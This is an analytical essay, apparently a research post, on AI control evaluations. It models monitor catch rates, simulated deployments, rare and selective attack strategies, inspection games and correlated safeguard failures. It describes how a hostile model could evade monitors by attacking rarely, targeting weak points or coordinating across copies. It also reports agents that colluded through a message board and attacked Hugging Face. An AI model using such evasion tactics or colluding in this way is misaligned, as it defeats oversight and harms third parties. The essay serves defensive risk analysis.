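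Olmo and colleagues, like METR, set their cutoffs at 5%. Reviewing 5% of five million hour-long trajectories a week would mean 250,000 reviews, 5,000 times as many as Anthropic's researchers read. A catch rate from such a test can apply to a real company only if AI systems do nearly all the closer review, and the developer then has to measure how often those systems recognise an attack. If the developer instead raised the cutoff until people could read everything above it, most attacks would go unread. In the bell-curve example, reviewing 0.01% of trajectories catches 11% of attacks, and reviewing one in a million catches about 1%.

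For the same review workload, a second round of automated filtering can pass many more attacks to reviewers than a higher cutoff would, even if it discards many real attacks. thezvi reports that Anthropic's filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, and that in two cases they also removed most of the true positives. Suppose the monitor in the bell-curve example flags 1% of a million honest trajectories and 57% of attacks, and a filter then removes 184 of every 185 false alarms and half of the flagged attacks. Reviewers then have 54 false alarms to read instead of 10,000, and 28% of attacks still reach them. Raising the cutoff alone to reach the same workload would leave only 9%. The filter is more dangerous if it tends to discard the same kinds of attack every time, which is thezvi's main worry.

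Anthropic argues that its monitoring is sufficient even if it misses some attacks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company expects a model that is causing harm to make repeated attempts, many of them in monitored activity, so the company would probably detect at least one and then limit the damage. The calculation for attempts is the same as for steps. At a catch rate of 18% per attempt, four independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one catch. At 0.2% coverage, with the same flagging and recognition rates, reaching even odds takes about 480 attempts.

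Anthropic makes this argument for harms it could still reverse after a catch, where eventually detecting one attempt may be enough. It would not be enough for weight theft. With d at 18% and u at 41%, ten attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one catch if the company let all of them run. But the first attempt to end in either a catch or a theft would be a theft 69% of the time.

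## How well test environments predict catch rates in deployment

Two of the numbers used to calculate S, the share of attacks that the monitor flags and the share that succeed, come from attacks in a proxy environment. Redwood Research considers control evaluations useful only if their lessons transfer to real deployments. A developer therefore needs to know how much S in its own systems is likely to differ from S in the test, and whether it is likely to be higher or lower.

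### Differences that bias the safety score

If the agent has less access in the test than in the deployment, the test's S is too high, because some attacks that fail in the test would succeed in the deployment. In the running example, 5% of attacks fail unnoticed. If wider permissions turned all of those into successes, u would double to 10% and S would fall from 94.7% to 90%. Incomplete logging in the deployment also makes the test's S too high. In a test, the monitor can usually read everything the agent did, but a company's logs may omit some of it, which lowers d.

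A weak red team also makes the test's S too high. UK AISI's *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents* acknowledges that its results may understate what a red team could do, partly because its red team could change only the agent's instructions, not retrain the model. A future model may also be better at attacking than the one in the test. The conservative assumptions that Redwood Research describes have the opposite effect. An agent that knows exactly which safeguards are in use should get more attacks through than one that has to guess, so if the test gives the agent this knowledge and the deployed model has to guess, the test's S is too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

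Different tasks and codebases can bias S in either direction. Attacks may be easier to disguise in one company's code than in another's, and harmful goals may be harder to reach. Testing on a copy of the company's own code helps, but *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* points out that the inputs will probably still differ from those in deployment.

S can change even if the attacks are identical, because the review cutoff depends on how honest work scores. In the earlier bell-curve example, a monitor with an audit budget of 5% flags 80% of attacks. Suppose real work scores half a standard deviation higher than the honest trajectories in the test. If the developer keeps the cutoff from the test, the monitor flags 13% of honest work, and reviewers have two and a half times as much to read as planned. If the developer raises the cutoff to restore the 5% rate, the monitor flags only 64% of attacks.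 Assuming half of the missed attacks succeed, S then falls from 89% to 78%, and the ceiling on the risk doubles from 11% to 22%. If real work instead looks less suspicious than the honest work in the test, the developer can lower the cutoff, and the true S is higher than the test estimate.

### Simulating the deployment's own tasks

Olmo and colleagues measured how large the error from different tasks and codebases can be, and tried to reduce it by having a language model imitate the deployment environment. A working copy of a company's systems can be too expensive to build, or impossible if the agent depends on many outside services. But a company usually has records of its agents' past work and copies of its code, so the researchers based the imitation on those.

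The attacking agent issues commands, but instead of running them, a second model, the simulator, writes the responses that the real environment would have given. The agent uses these responses to decide what to do next. The simulator can consult an honest trajectory for the same legitimate task and search the code. If neither shows what the response should be, it makes up a plausible one. The monitors then score the finished trajectory as usual.

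Since the attack never happened, no automatic scorer can check whether it worked. A third model, the judge, reads the trajectory and estimates the probability that the attack would have succeeded. An error in the predicted S can therefore come from the simulator or the judge.

To test the predictions, the researchers needed a stand-in for deployment where they could also carry out the attacks. They used LinuxArena, the set of ten software environments they had drawn their 1,000 task pairs from. The agent attacked each pair twice in simulation and twice for real, with the same instructions, and the same five monitors scored all the results.

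For comparison, the researchers ran 1,000 real attacks in Redwood Research's BashArena, a different test environment, and used the results to predict S in LinuxArena. This is closer to what a developer does when it applies a catch rate from a published control evaluation to its own agents.

### How close the predictions came

At an audit budget of 5%, the simulation's predictions of S had a root mean squared error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the predictions from BashArena. This measure gives large misses extra weight because it squares each gap between predicted and actual S. The researchers calculated the error separately for each monitor and then averaged the results, so that a prediction that was too high for one monitor could not cancel one that was too low for another.

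The attacks in BashArena were real, so their larger error came from the change of environment. The monitors' average suspicion scores also show this effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, the BashArena average differed from the LinuxArena average by 2.8 points, while the simulated average differed from it by only 0.26.

The BashArena results apparently understated how well the safeguards would work in LinuxArena. Olmo and colleagues sorted the attacks into 49 groups, and for most groups the BashArena results implied that about 30% of attacks would succeed undetected. In about four-fifths of the groups, fewer than 30% did so in LinuxArena. With another pair of environments, the test results could easily overstate how well the safeguards work.

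A hostile model might attack where the safeguards are weakest, so the study also measures how much of the variation between parts of the deployment the simulation explains. A score of 0% means the predictions are no better than assigning the overall average to every environment, and 100% means they have no systematic error.

| What the simulation predicts | Variation explained between environments | Between categories of harmful task | Between individual task pairs |
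|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 80% | 87% | 71% |
| Suspicion score | 85% | About 100% | 89% |
| Safety score (S) | 78% | 95% | – |

These percentages refer to squared errors, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. If the simulation explains 78% of the variation between environments, 22% of the squared error remains. Using the simulation to predict S for each environment would therefore still leave √0.22, or about 47%, of the error from using the average S for all of them.

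Errors in opposite directions also cancelled. The judge estimated that simulated attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time on average, almost the same as the 25.5% for real attacks. But when the same judge assessed records of real attacks, its estimates were 3.7 percentage points too high on average. If it overestimated the success of simulated attacks by as much, the simulator must have made attacks fail slightly too often. The two errors may not cancel in another company's systems.

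The errors in attack success were also very uneven. Five of the 92 harmful tasks accounted for about half of the total squared error. Predictions for some of the 49 groups of similar attacks were badly wrong. In one group, 35% of the real attacks succeeded undetected but none of the simulated ones did, and in another, 2% of the real attacks did, compared with 38% of the simulated ones. Those groups contained about a dozen attacks or fewer, so chance probably explains part of the difference. Still, a developer worried about one specific harm can't assume that the 3.6-point error applies to it.

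### What an error in S does to the risk

For a developer that stops at the first catch, a predicted S of 95% means a predicted ceiling of 5% on the risk. An error of 3.6 points either way puts the true S between 91.4% and 98.6%, and the ceiling between 1.4% and 8.6%, which is a sixfold range. The same error matters more the better the safeguards are:

| Predicted S | Predicted ceiling on the risk | Ceiling if S is off by 3.6 points | Ceiling if S is off by 10.1 points |
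|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 16.4% to 23.6% | 9.9% to 30.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.4% to 13.6% | 0% to 20.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 1.4% to 8.6% | 0% to 15.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0% to 4.6% | 0% to 11.1% |

If the share of decisive attacks stays the same, the sixfold range applies to the risk with stopping at any attack rate, because that risk is always the product of 1 − S and the probability of a decisive attack. At a company that never stops, the range is narrower as a ratio but wider in percentage points. With ten expected attacks, 95% of them decisive, the risk is 12% if S is 98.6%, 38% if S is 95%, and 56% if S is 91.4%.

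The true S can also be outside these ranges, since 3.6 points is a typical error and not a maximum. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of predictions are off by more than 3.6 points, and one in twenty overstates S by more than 5.9 points. A developer with a predicted S of 95% that wants an upper bound on 1 − S at 95% confidence should therefore use about 11%.

Errors of this size are too large for strict safety thresholds. In the earlier example, a developer with a P(hostile) of 20% and no claim about the attack rate needed an S of at least 99.5% to keep the overall risk below 0.1%. S could therefore be at most half a percentage point below 100%, and the simulation's typical error is seven times that. The error may be smaller for very strong safeguards, because S can't exceed 100% and varies less by chance near that limit. The study gives only one error figure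 for all five monitors, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

A larger simulation would remove some of the error. Olmo and colleagues drew the task pairs for the prediction and those for the outcome separately, so the 3.6-point error includes chance variation from both draws. The simulation matched BashArena's error of 10.1 points with fewer than 50 task pairs. If chance variation is about the same in both draws and shrinks in the usual way as the sample grows, these figures imply that chance accounts for roughly two-thirds of the squared error at full size, and that the systematic error is about 2 points. With a 2-point error, the ceiling for a predicted S of 95% would be between 3% and 7%.

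### What the study leaves untested

The "deployment" in this study was also a test environment. Its tasks and code may be tidier than a real company's, and a large internal system may be much harder to simulate. The study also used the same attacking model in both settings and set the review cutoff for both from the same honest trajectories. The 3.6 points therefore don't account for a future model that attacks better than the red team's, or for honest work that looks different from those trajectories. They also leave out errors in the developer's estimates of coverage, recognition and timeliness.

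The method assumes that the simulator is trustworthy. A hostile simulator could help the attacking agent hide successful attacks, which would inflate S, and Olmo and colleagues say they don't know how to get reliable results in that case. Their simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was newer than the attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer evaluating its most advanced model may have to use either an older model as the simulator, which might imitate the environment less well, or a copy of the model it doesn't trust.

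The researchers also did not test what happens when a red team and a blue team use the simulator over many rounds. S could look too low if the red team ended up with attacks that work only because of errors in the simulator, or too high if the blue team ended up with a monitor that responds to peculiarities of simulated trajectories. In the one round the researchers tried, using simulated attacks to improve a monitor also helped it detect more real attacks.

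### Checking a prediction when real attacks are rare

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* could compare its forecasts of misbehaviour rates with the real rates after release, because ordinary misbehaviour turns up regularly. But a company may go years without a real attack, or without knowing it had one, so it can check a predicted catch rate only in parts.

Honest traffic is the easiest part to check. If the monitor flagged 5% of honest trajectories in the test, the developer can see within days whether it flags 5% or 13% of real ones. Among a million trajectories, chance would move the figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. A large difference means the test's cutoff is wrong for this deployment, but the developer learns nothing from a match about how attacks would score.

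Companies measure the catch rate, d, by planting synthetic attacks, which GovAI wants them to report on in more detail. Suppose a developer plants 100 in its live monitoring system, and reviewers recognise 90 in time. The 95% range for d is then about 83% to 94%. If half of the missed attacks would succeed, the ceiling on the risk is between 3% and 9%, which is about as uncertain as the simulation's prediction. The developer would need to plant about 270 attacks to narrow the range for d to 3.6 percentage points either way.

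Running the same synthetic attacks through the monitor in the test environment would also help. If the monitor flags 90% of them there and only 70% in the live system, differences in the attacks can't explain the gap, so the developer can look for missing logs or differences in what the monitor receives. But if the synthetic attacks are easier to spot than real ones would be, both figures will overstate the share of real attacks the monitor would catch, even if they match.

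Real incidents also provide some evidence. METR found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality. The number of catches doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many instances the monitors missed. Incidents that staff discover independently are more useful for estimating it. If a monitor had already flagged all 20 such incidents, its true catch rate for incidents of that kind is probably at least 86%. That figure is too optimistic for a careful attacker, since the incidents that staff notice tend to be blatant.

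Reviewing random trajectories that the monitor did not flag avoids this bias, but it takes far too much work when attacks are rare. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find no attack, the usual 95% upper bound is three missed attacks per 10,000. In a deployment of a million trajectories, that still allows for 300 missed attacks.

A developer that relies on simulation can test the simulator on honest work, for which it has plenty of real records. Olmo and colleagues did this with agent sessions from inside Redwood Research, none of which contained an attack. They showed a language model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 41% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected by chance. The simulated continuations also resembled the real sessions more closely than honest work from LinuxArena did.

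This check is more reliable for identifying a bad simulator than for confirming a good one. LinuxArena tested having the simulator criticise and revise its own responses. The trajectories became harder to tell from real ones, but the predictions about attacks got worse, apparently because the simulator invented plausible network problems that the real environment didn't have.

None of these checks shows whether an attack would have succeeded, and u depends on that. To find out, the developer needs to run attacks somewhere safe. Copying all of its systems may be impossible, but it could build working copies of a few services, attack them, and compare the results with the simulation's predictions for those services. The developer should include the harms it most fears, even if they are the hardest to reproduce, because a handful of harmful tasks produced half of the squared error in LinuxArena.

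## Attackers that strike rarely or choose their targets

A safety score averaged over test attacks describes a model that attacks at typical moments and in typical places. A hostile model may instead attack so rarely that testing never reveals an attack, or attack only where the safeguards are weakest. Rare attacks limit what a developer can learn, both before release and from random audits afterwards. Selective attacks change which values of d and u to use in the risk formulas.

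### Attacks too rare to see in testing

Suppose a model attacks at each opportunity with probability p, and the developer watches m opportunities before release. If the opportunities are independent, the probability of seeing no attack is

(1 − p)^m

With p = 1 in 100,000 and m = 10,000, this is 90%. The same model would make ten attacks on average over the million opportunities in the running example.

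If a model attacks with probability p at each opportunity, the developer has to watch about 3/p opportunities for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. When p is 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 opportunities, and a 99% chance takes about 460,000. According to *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026), some leading models can take a harmless action about once in 100,000 times when told to, but the experiments did not test whether a model would choose to misbehave that rarely.

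A developer that doesn't know p can still calculate the worst-case risk. A hostile model causes a catastrophe only if it gets through the test and then succeeds in deployment. A model that attacks often is unlikely to get through the test, and one that attacks very rarely is unlikely to succeed in deployment, so the risk is highest at an attack rate in between. The table gives this maximum for the running example, assuming the developer cancels the release if it sees even one attack.

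| Opportunities watched before release | Highest risk without stopping | Highest risk with stopping at the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 3.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8% | 1.3% |

A test of 10,000 opportunities barely reduces the risk for a developer that would stop the deployment after catching one attack anyway. If the test has as many opportunities as the deployment, the risk falls below 2% even for a developer that never stops. But at the company in the earlier example, only one task in 200 offered an opportunity to steal the weights, so a million test opportunities would take 200 million simulated tasks. And if the model recognises 99% of the test tasks and behaves well on those, a million opportunities provide only as much evidence as 10,000 that it doesn't recognise.

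### Random audits over a long deployment

After release, a developer can have reviewers read a random share of the agents' work. If they read a share q of it and recognise every attack they read, the probability of catching at least one of n independent attacks is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share reviewed (q) | One attack | At least one of 100 | At least one of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
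| 1% | 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |

A 1% audit is therefore almost useless against a theft of weights that takes one attack, but it would probably detect a sabotage campaign that needs 300 harmful acts before the campaign was complete. At two acts a week, the first detection would come after about a year on average.

Random selection doesn't depend on how suspicious the work looks, so an attack that the monitor always misses is as likely to be reviewed as any other, provided that nobody can predict which work the reviewers will read. Reviewers still have to recognise the attack. If they recognise only half of the attacks they read, the probability of catching at least one of 300 attacks falls from 95% to 78%.

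Delays in review also increase the risk. Suppose a model commits ten harmful acts a day and reviewers read each sampled act a month later. By the time they read the first sampled attack, the model has committed about 300 more. A harm that needed 300 acts would be complete, even though prompt review of that sample could have stopped it.

However long a deployment lasts, a 1% audit that finds nothing can't rule out a handful of attacks. As with the 10,000 clean reviews in the previous section, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 300 attacks. If the company doubles the length of the deployment and the audit still finds nothing, the bound on the attack rate halves, but the bound on the total number of attacks stays at about 300 because there were twice as many opportunities to attack.

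### When the attacker picks the weakest point

The risk formulas use the average d and u over the attacks the model makes, so a model that chooses which opportunities to attack can face much weaker safeguards than the overall average suggests.

Suppose u is 1% at 95% of opportunities and 20% at the other 5%. The overall average is just under 2%, but a model that attacks only at the weaker opportunities has a 20% chance of success each time. With ten expected attacks, the risk without stopping rises from 18% to 86%. If 95% of attacks are decisive at both kinds of opportunity, the ceiling with stopping rises from 2% to 21%. A deployment with a million opportunities has 50,000 of the weaker ones, far more than ten attacks require.

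The most dangerous kind of opportunity can depend on how many times the model attacks. In another example with invented rates, the safeguards catch 75% of attacks at the first kind of opportunity, and 20% succeed uncaught. At the second kind, the safeguards catch 10%, another 10% succeed uncaught, and the rest fail unnoticed. A single attack is twice as likely to succeed at the first kind. But if the model can keep trying until the developer catches it, the risk is at most 21% at the first kind and 50% at the second. An analyst looking for the worst case should use the highest u for a single attack and the lowest S for repeated attacks.

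The standard deviation of about 20 percentage points that Olmo and colleagues found in S between categories of harmful task matters a great deal. Suppose that the average S over all categories is 90%, an invented figure. Since no category can be above 100%, a standard deviation of 20 points requires at least one category to have an S of 50% or less. For example, a fifth of the categories could be at 50% and the rest at 100%. A model that attacked only in the weak categories would then face a ceiling of 50% instead of 10%.

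The analyst should look for the weakest point only among the opportunities that can lead to the catastrophe being estimated. If that catastrophe is the theft of weights, poor detection of deleted customer records doesn't raise the risk unless deleting them is a step towards the theft. The spread within a single kind of harm may also be smaller than 20 points, because that figure compares different kinds.

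A developer can look for weak categories by testing each one separately. In the same study, simulated attacks predicted each category's S with a typical systematic error of 4.6 points, compared with 20 points from using the overall average for every category. But dividing the test attacks among many categories leaves few in each, so one category may look worst only by chance. Suppose 20 categories all have a true S of 95% and the developer observes 50 decisive attacks in each. The worst category will typically have about six uncaught successes, which gives an S of 88% and more than doubles the apparent ceiling. Running a new set of attacks in that category would show whether the weakness is real.

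### What inspection games add

Arms control, tax audits and ticket checks raise the same problem, and game theorists have studied it since the 1960s. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and treats it as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike in an ordinary test, the inspectee can manipulate the data to conceal a violation.

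In the simplest game, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that, whatever the outcome, one side would want to change its choice to thwart the other, which would then want to change too. The only stable solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works this out for ticket checks on public transport. A passenger who never pays expects to lose the fine multiplied by the probability of a check, so paying and not paying cost the same when

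probability of a check = fare / fine

The inspector breaks even on checks when

share of passengers who don't pay = cost of a check / fine

For example, if the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50, the transport company checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers travel without paying.

More generally, each side's rate depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) shows this for a version of the game in which the inspector doesn't keep the fine. In that version, a harsher punishment lowers the inspection rate but doesn't change the crime rate, which is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal. If a review costs a developer $10 and catching an attack is worth $10 million to it (both figures are invented), the equilibrium attack rate is one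 in a million, or one expected attack in the running example. Cheaper reviews would lower the rate, because the developer would find it worthwhile to look for rarer attacks.

An equilibrium rate like this can't replace a measured value of a. It applies to a model that weighs its chances and responds to the developer's incentives, and a real model may do neither. The rate also depends on getting both sides' payoffs roughly right. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a textbook chapter, questions the common assumption that whatever one side gains the other loses, because both sides want to avoid false alarms.

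Inspection can also deter. In Avenhaus's model of arms control without false alarms, a state obeys a treaty if the probability of detecting a violation is greater than

gain from an undetected violation / (gain from an undetected violation + loss from a detected one)

If a violator would gain nine times as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from a detected one, the inspector needs a detection probability above 90% to deter it. A 1% random audit deters only a violator that would lose more than 99 times as much if detected as it would gain if undetected. Nobody knows what a hostile model would gain or lose, and a model that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little to lose. A developer therefore has no good basis for claiming that deterrence lowers the attack rate.

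#### Spreading a limited number of inspections

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. An inspection catches any violation in the same period, and the game ends at the first catch, much like a deployment that the developer stops after catching an attack. The inspector never learns of violations in uninspected periods. If a catch brings no penalty beyond the end of the game, the inspector's best schedule makes every possible set of inspection periods equally likely.

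With ten inspections over 100 periods, a single violation succeeds 90% of the time. A violator that attempts as many as it can averages about eight successes before the game ends. The best inspection schedule is the same whether the violator intends one violation or many, so a developer can choose it without knowing how many its model would attempt.

If being caught does bring a penalty, the later periods need more protection. In von Stengel's game the inspectee can count the inspections, so once the inspector has used them all, further violations can't be caught. With one inspection, three periods and a penalty equal to the reward for a violation, the inspector should inspect the first period with probability 25%, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. A developer with a fixed monthly quota of reviews could likewise use them all before the month ends, leaving the remaining work unreviewed.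 Selecting each piece of work independently at random avoids this, because the probability of review never falls to zero.

The developer can also announce its review rate, for example 1% of the work, provided it keeps secret which 1% it reviews. Avenhaus and colleagues emphasise that the inspector can announce a strategy and commit to it, which is known as leadership. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Announcing the rate also fits the usual assumption in control evaluations that the agent knows which safeguards are in use.

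#### Where to put the reviewers

Avenhaus reports that when some violations are more profitable than others, the inspector has to make more effort where the profit is higher, and the violations also concentrate there. In the example with two kinds of opportunity, suppose the company can do 10,000 reviews, and each review would stop an attack before it did any harm. If the company spreads them evenly, they cover 1% of the work and reduce the highest u from 20% to 19.8%. If it uses them only on the 50,000 weaker opportunities, they cover 20% of those and reduce the highest u to 16%. The company would need 47,500 reviews there to bring u down to 1%, the same as for the rest. It might do better to improve the safeguards at those points or remove the access that creates them.

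Real inspections can differ from the model in ways that help the violator. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although in the model's equilibrium they should break even. Avenhaus notes that the actual fares, fines and number of checks were roughly consistent with the model's recommended inspection rate. He suggests that habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and that the checks took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. Similarly, a developer that mainly reviews one team's work, or work done during office hours, reviews attacks elsewhere or at other times at a lower rate than its overall review rate.

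### Limits on a selective attacker

The worst case assumes that the model correctly identifies where the safeguards are weak, but it may make mistakes. Suppose that, in the same two-kind example, it identifies 90% of the opportunities with weak safeguards but also mistakes 10% of the others for weak ones. Only about a third of the opportunities it picks then have weak safeguards, and its average chance of success is 7%. That is well below the 20% of a perfect selector, but still more than three times the overall average.

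Olmo and colleagues' results give some idea of how hard such judgements are. Even with records of honest work on the same tasks, their simulation mispredicted the success rate of attacks on individual pairs of tasks by about 19 points, when the true rates had a standard deviation of 35.5 points. If a model's own estimates had independent errors of that size, an opportunity it rated 40 points above average would really be only about 31 points above. This is only a rough guide, because an attacking model might have more or less information about its situation than the simulator had. The 19-point error also covers only whether the attack would work, and the model would have to predict the monitor's reaction too.

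Separate copies of the model may also be unable to coordinate. Suppose a hostile model would do best by making exactly one attack in the whole deployment. If each copy has to decide independently, their best strategy is to attack at random, with a probability that gives one attack on average. There is then a 37% chance of no attack, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. In the running example, the risk is 5% if the model makes exactly one attack, but 3.2% if it makes one on average and the developer stops at the first catch.

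This handicap nearly disappears if the copies attack more often, since ten expected attacks are enough to bring the risk to its ceiling of 5.3%. It matters more when the copies choose their targets, because a copy that sees only its own task can't tell whether another copy has a better opportunity. Copies that share memory or messages may be able to compare opportunities, and the conservative assumption in control evaluations is that they can follow one coordinated strategy.

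Finally, a model that waits for an unusually weak point may never meet one. Suppose an opportunity with a u of 60% arises once a year on average, at a random time, and the company replaces the model after three months. The opportunity has a 22% chance of arising in time, so waiting for it gives a 13% chance of success, compared with 5% for an ordinary attack made immediately. If such an opportunity arises only once in five years on average, waiting gives about 3%, and the model would do better to attack immediately. The developer may also repair the weak point while the model waits.

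These limits lower the risk less when weak points are common. If one task in 20 has a weak point, a model loses very little by waiting for one. An analyst can discount a weakness that appears once in several years, but should assume that a hostile model will find one that appears every day.

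## Attacks and safeguards that fail together

If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying the two figures suggests that only 1% of attacks get past both. That is right only if the safeguards fail independently. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

The second factor is 10% if the safeguards are independent. If they always miss the same attacks, it is 100%, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

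Safeguards can fail together because they rely on the same parts. One outage can cut off the logs that two monitors read, and monitors built on the same language model may miss the same attacks. Safeguards can also fail together because some attacks are harder for all of them to catch. Suppose that one attack in ten is careful, and that each of two safeguards misses 55% of careful attacks and 5% of the others. Each then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of attack, 3.3% of attacks get past both, rather than the 1% found by multiplying the overall miss rates. If a hostile model makes only careful attacks, 30% get past both.

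*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. The tools it reviews include copulas, which can represent correlation between uncertain inputs, and Bayesian networks, which give each event a probability that depends on its causes. The simplest useful network for two safeguards has one cause that disables both, and nuclear engineers have used this kind of model for decades.

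### The beta-factor model

A nuclear plant may have two or more pumps for the same job in case one breaks down. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause, such as a design flaw or a maintenance error, disables several of them. The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable the whole group, and that the rest are independent. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then

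P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Each of the two safeguards misses 10% of attacks, so Q is 10%. With an illustrative β of 10%, 1% of attacks get past both safeguards through shared failures and 0.81% through independent failures, for a total of about 1.8%.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Attacks that get past two safeguards | Attacks that get past three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
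| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

With β at 10%, adding more safeguards of the same kind cannot bring the joint miss rate below 1%. Dependence also matters more when the safeguards are better. Two independent safeguards that each missed only 1% of attacks would have a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but with the same β the rate would be 0.11%, eleven times as high.

This can decide whether a deployment meets a risk threshold. Suppose half of the attacks that get past both safeguards succeed, P(hostile) is 20%, and the developer stops at the first catch. If the safeguards are independent, the overall risk is at most about 0.1%, the example threshold used earlier. With β at 10%, that limit rises to 0.18%.

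### Estimating the shared part

Nuclear analysts estimate β from failure records. If 5 of a group's 50 recorded component failures had a shared cause, β is about 10%. But shared failures are rare, so real records of them are sparse. Kelly and Hemphill (1988) therefore used simulated data to compare the beta-factor method with several others in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*.

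One remedy is to start with estimates based on general experience and update them with more specific data. Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* supplies such estimates for the alpha-factor model, a more detailed version of the beta-factor model that distinguishes between the failure of two components, three components and so on. According to Rowlands and El-Shanawany's *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, analysts of Britain's gas-cooled reactors normally use beta factors from a procedure called the Unified Partial Method. These analysts could take alpha factors from international databases for component types that gas-cooled reactors share with water-cooled ones.

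AI companies have published too little about the attacks their safeguards miss for anyone to build a similar database, and a β estimated for pumps isn't evidence about monitors. But a developer can run both safeguards on the same planted attacks and count how many get past both. If 18 out of 1,000 do, the 95% range for the joint miss rate is about 1.1% to 2.8%. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, β could then be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. A test with 100 attacks would be nearly useless for estimating β, because the expected number of joint misses is 1 if the safeguards fail independently and only 1.8 if β is 10%.

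A developer that has measured the joint miss rate directly doesn't need the model for the failures its test covers, but it still has to add causes the test leaves out, such as an outage in the live system or a monitor that deliberately helps the agent. A 1% chance that such a cause disables both safeguards during an attack adds about one percentage point to the joint miss rate.

The error can also go the other way. If one safeguard is good at catching the attacks the other misses, fewer than 1% of attacks get past both. This is a reason to combine different kinds of safeguard, but the developer has to show by testing that they miss different attacks.

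### Attacks that succeed or fail together

Repeated attacks can also succeed or fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, every attack has the same outcome as the first. For example, u could average 5% because one kind of attack in twenty always succeeds and the others never do. Repeating the same kind of attack then doesn't change the model's chance of success.

The beta-binomial model covers the cases between this extreme and full independence. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the beta factor.) It draws u once from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and then uses that value for every attack in the series. The curve has two parameters, v and w, and

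average u = v / (v + w)

correlation between any two attacks = 1 / (v + w + 1)

The probability that none of n attacks succeeds is

[w / (v + w)] × [(w + 1) / (v + w + 1)] × … × [(w + n − 1) / (v + w + n − 1)]

Each bracket is the chance that the next attack fails if all earlier attacks failed. The brackets get closer to 1 because each failed attack makes a low u more likely. If u were fixed, every bracket would be 1 − u.

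The table compares four cases with the same average u of 5%, at a company that never stops after a catch. All inputs are illustrative.

| How u varies | At least one success in 10 attacks | At least five in 10 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5% | 40% | 0.006% | 99.4% |
| Correlation of 9% (v = 0.5, w = 9.5) | 31% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Correlation of 33% (v = 0.1, w = 1.9) | 19% | 3.3% | 34% |
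| Always 0% or 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The expected number of successes in ten attacks is 0.5 in every row. Correlation concentrates these successes in fewer series of ten attacks, so at least one success becomes less likely and many successes become more likely. In the third row, u is below 0.04% half the time and above 20% about one time in twelve. Assuming independence is therefore cautious for weight theft, which takes one success, but it can understate the risk of sabotage that takes several.

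Stopping at the first catch removes the effect for a harm that needs one success. If 95% of attacks of every kind are decisive, the ceiling stays at 5.3% however u varies, because the first decisive attack settles the outcome. But if a harm needs three successes before any catch, the ceiling of 0.015% in the running example depends on the attacks' outcomes being independent. Suppose 1 − S is 50% for a tenth of the kinds of attack and 0.3% for the rest, which leaves the average at 5.3%. The ceiling for three successes is then about 1.25%, more than 80 times as high.

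Correlation also makes a control evaluation less informative than its number of attacks suggests. In the earlier example of 500 attacks with no uncaught success, the upper bound of 0.6% on u assumed that the attacks were independent. Suppose the 500 attacks are ten variations on each of 50 ideas. With a correlation of 33% between variations on the same idea, the bound is about 1.5%. If all ten variations always shared the same outcome, the bound would be 5.8%.

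### The Hugging Face incident

Agents' decisions to attack can also be correlated. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, found that about 1,200 of the agents made contact through a shared message board. About 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

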